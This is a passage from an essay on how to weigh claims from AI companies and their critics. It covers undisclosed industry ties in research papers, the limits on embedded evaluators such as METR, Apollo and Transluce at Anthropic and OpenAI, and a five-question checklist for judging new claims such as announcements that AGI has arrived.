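In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. In the dispute over emergent abilities, the Google team and its Stanford critics could have chosen the scoring methods before anyone tested the next large model, instead of arguing about results they had already seen. But a company that is about to sell shares has little reason to join a study that might embarrass it.

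Disclosure rules are probably the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for language-technology research did not require conflict-of-interest statements, and they propose adding a checkbox at paper submission. Research on social media shows how badly voluntary disclosure can work. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from leading journals and found that 49% had ties to technology companies recent enough to disclose. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

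Bak-Coleman and colleagues defined ties to companies broadly, counting past research collaborations with a company's employees even if the new paper didn't discuss that company's product. They probably still missed many ties, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that journal editors listed on their own CVs.

People who urge caution about regulation have also failed to disclose their interests. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching AI policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of them, including a vice-president of Meta and co-founders of several technology companies, had business affiliations that the article didn't list. The seventeen later added a note saying that some of them had other affiliations, without naming them. Demanding more evidence can help an industry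 delay regulation, as tobacco companies showed in the 1960s. It can also be good advice, and readers can't tell which from a disclosure statement.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to try a more direct solution, letting people without shares see what their employees see. Anthropic says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially.

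METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to change their timelines in November.

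This access allowed METR to rule out some explanations that outsiders could not. It was confident, for example, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the second explanation is favourable to Anthropic, but readers can't tell which is right without more data.

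The public is unlikely to see the underlying evidence soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's.

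Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. The reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they probably knew fewer of its secrets. Closer access gives evaluators better evidence, but they may be able to publish less of it.

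Gyges (September 2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the industry to act as a check, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. A colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

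METR could lose access if it annoys the companies, and it admits that criticising redactions could have this effect. It also has an opposite incentive, because its work seems more important if AI is advancing dangerously fast. Even so, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, and after another review, in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of an earlier risk report.

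OpenAI announced its own programme for independent evaluators in November. Sam Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, told NPR that only two seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

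In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks from early December studying OpenAI's alignment tests and a few of its models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI has to approve its staff and can refuse requests for access, though Transluce will report what was refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The restriction on publishing is a serious limitation, because the public depends most on OpenAI's word about models that nobody outside the company can use.

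Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and the refusal might be informative, as silence can be from a company that usually announces its good news.

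These evaluators mainly study safety and the pace of research, and none has the job of deciding whether a company has built AGI. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have decided this, but the two companies dropped the panel along with the AGI clause.

### Reading a new claim

Most readers will never see inside an AI company, but they can still ask a few questions about a new claim:

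1. What would show that it is wrong? It helps to replace words such as "AGI" or "emergent" with something the system should be able to do by a certain date.
2. Can outsiders check it now? If they can, their results matter more than the speaker's motives.
3. If they can't, would this person probably have said the same thing even if it were false? Reputation and friendships matter here as well as money.
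4. Has anyone with the opposite interest accepted it, or has the speaker given something up because of it?
5. How much should it change our estimate, and what later result would change it back?

Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived does badly on the first question because he gave no definition or test. We can instead consider narrower claims about what Astra can do, some of which outsiders have checked. His post adds little to their results, since he had said much the same in March about weaker systems.

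Toby Walsh's prediction that Astra would fail at trivial tasks is better, though he would need to name the tasks. If a critic tried a thousand tasks and reported only the one that Astra failed, he would be selecting results just as a company does when it announces only its successful tests. The failure would be informative only if he also published the other 999 results.

Jacob Coxon's warning made one claim about what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed and another that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He had worked at both companies, so he was in a good position to know the first, but his experience is much weaker evidence for the second. Waiting for proof of the danger would be unsafe, so we also have to decide how likely it must be before we act. A 5% chance of human extinction, for example, would be far too low to justify saying that it will happen, but high enough to justify spending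 a great deal to prevent it.
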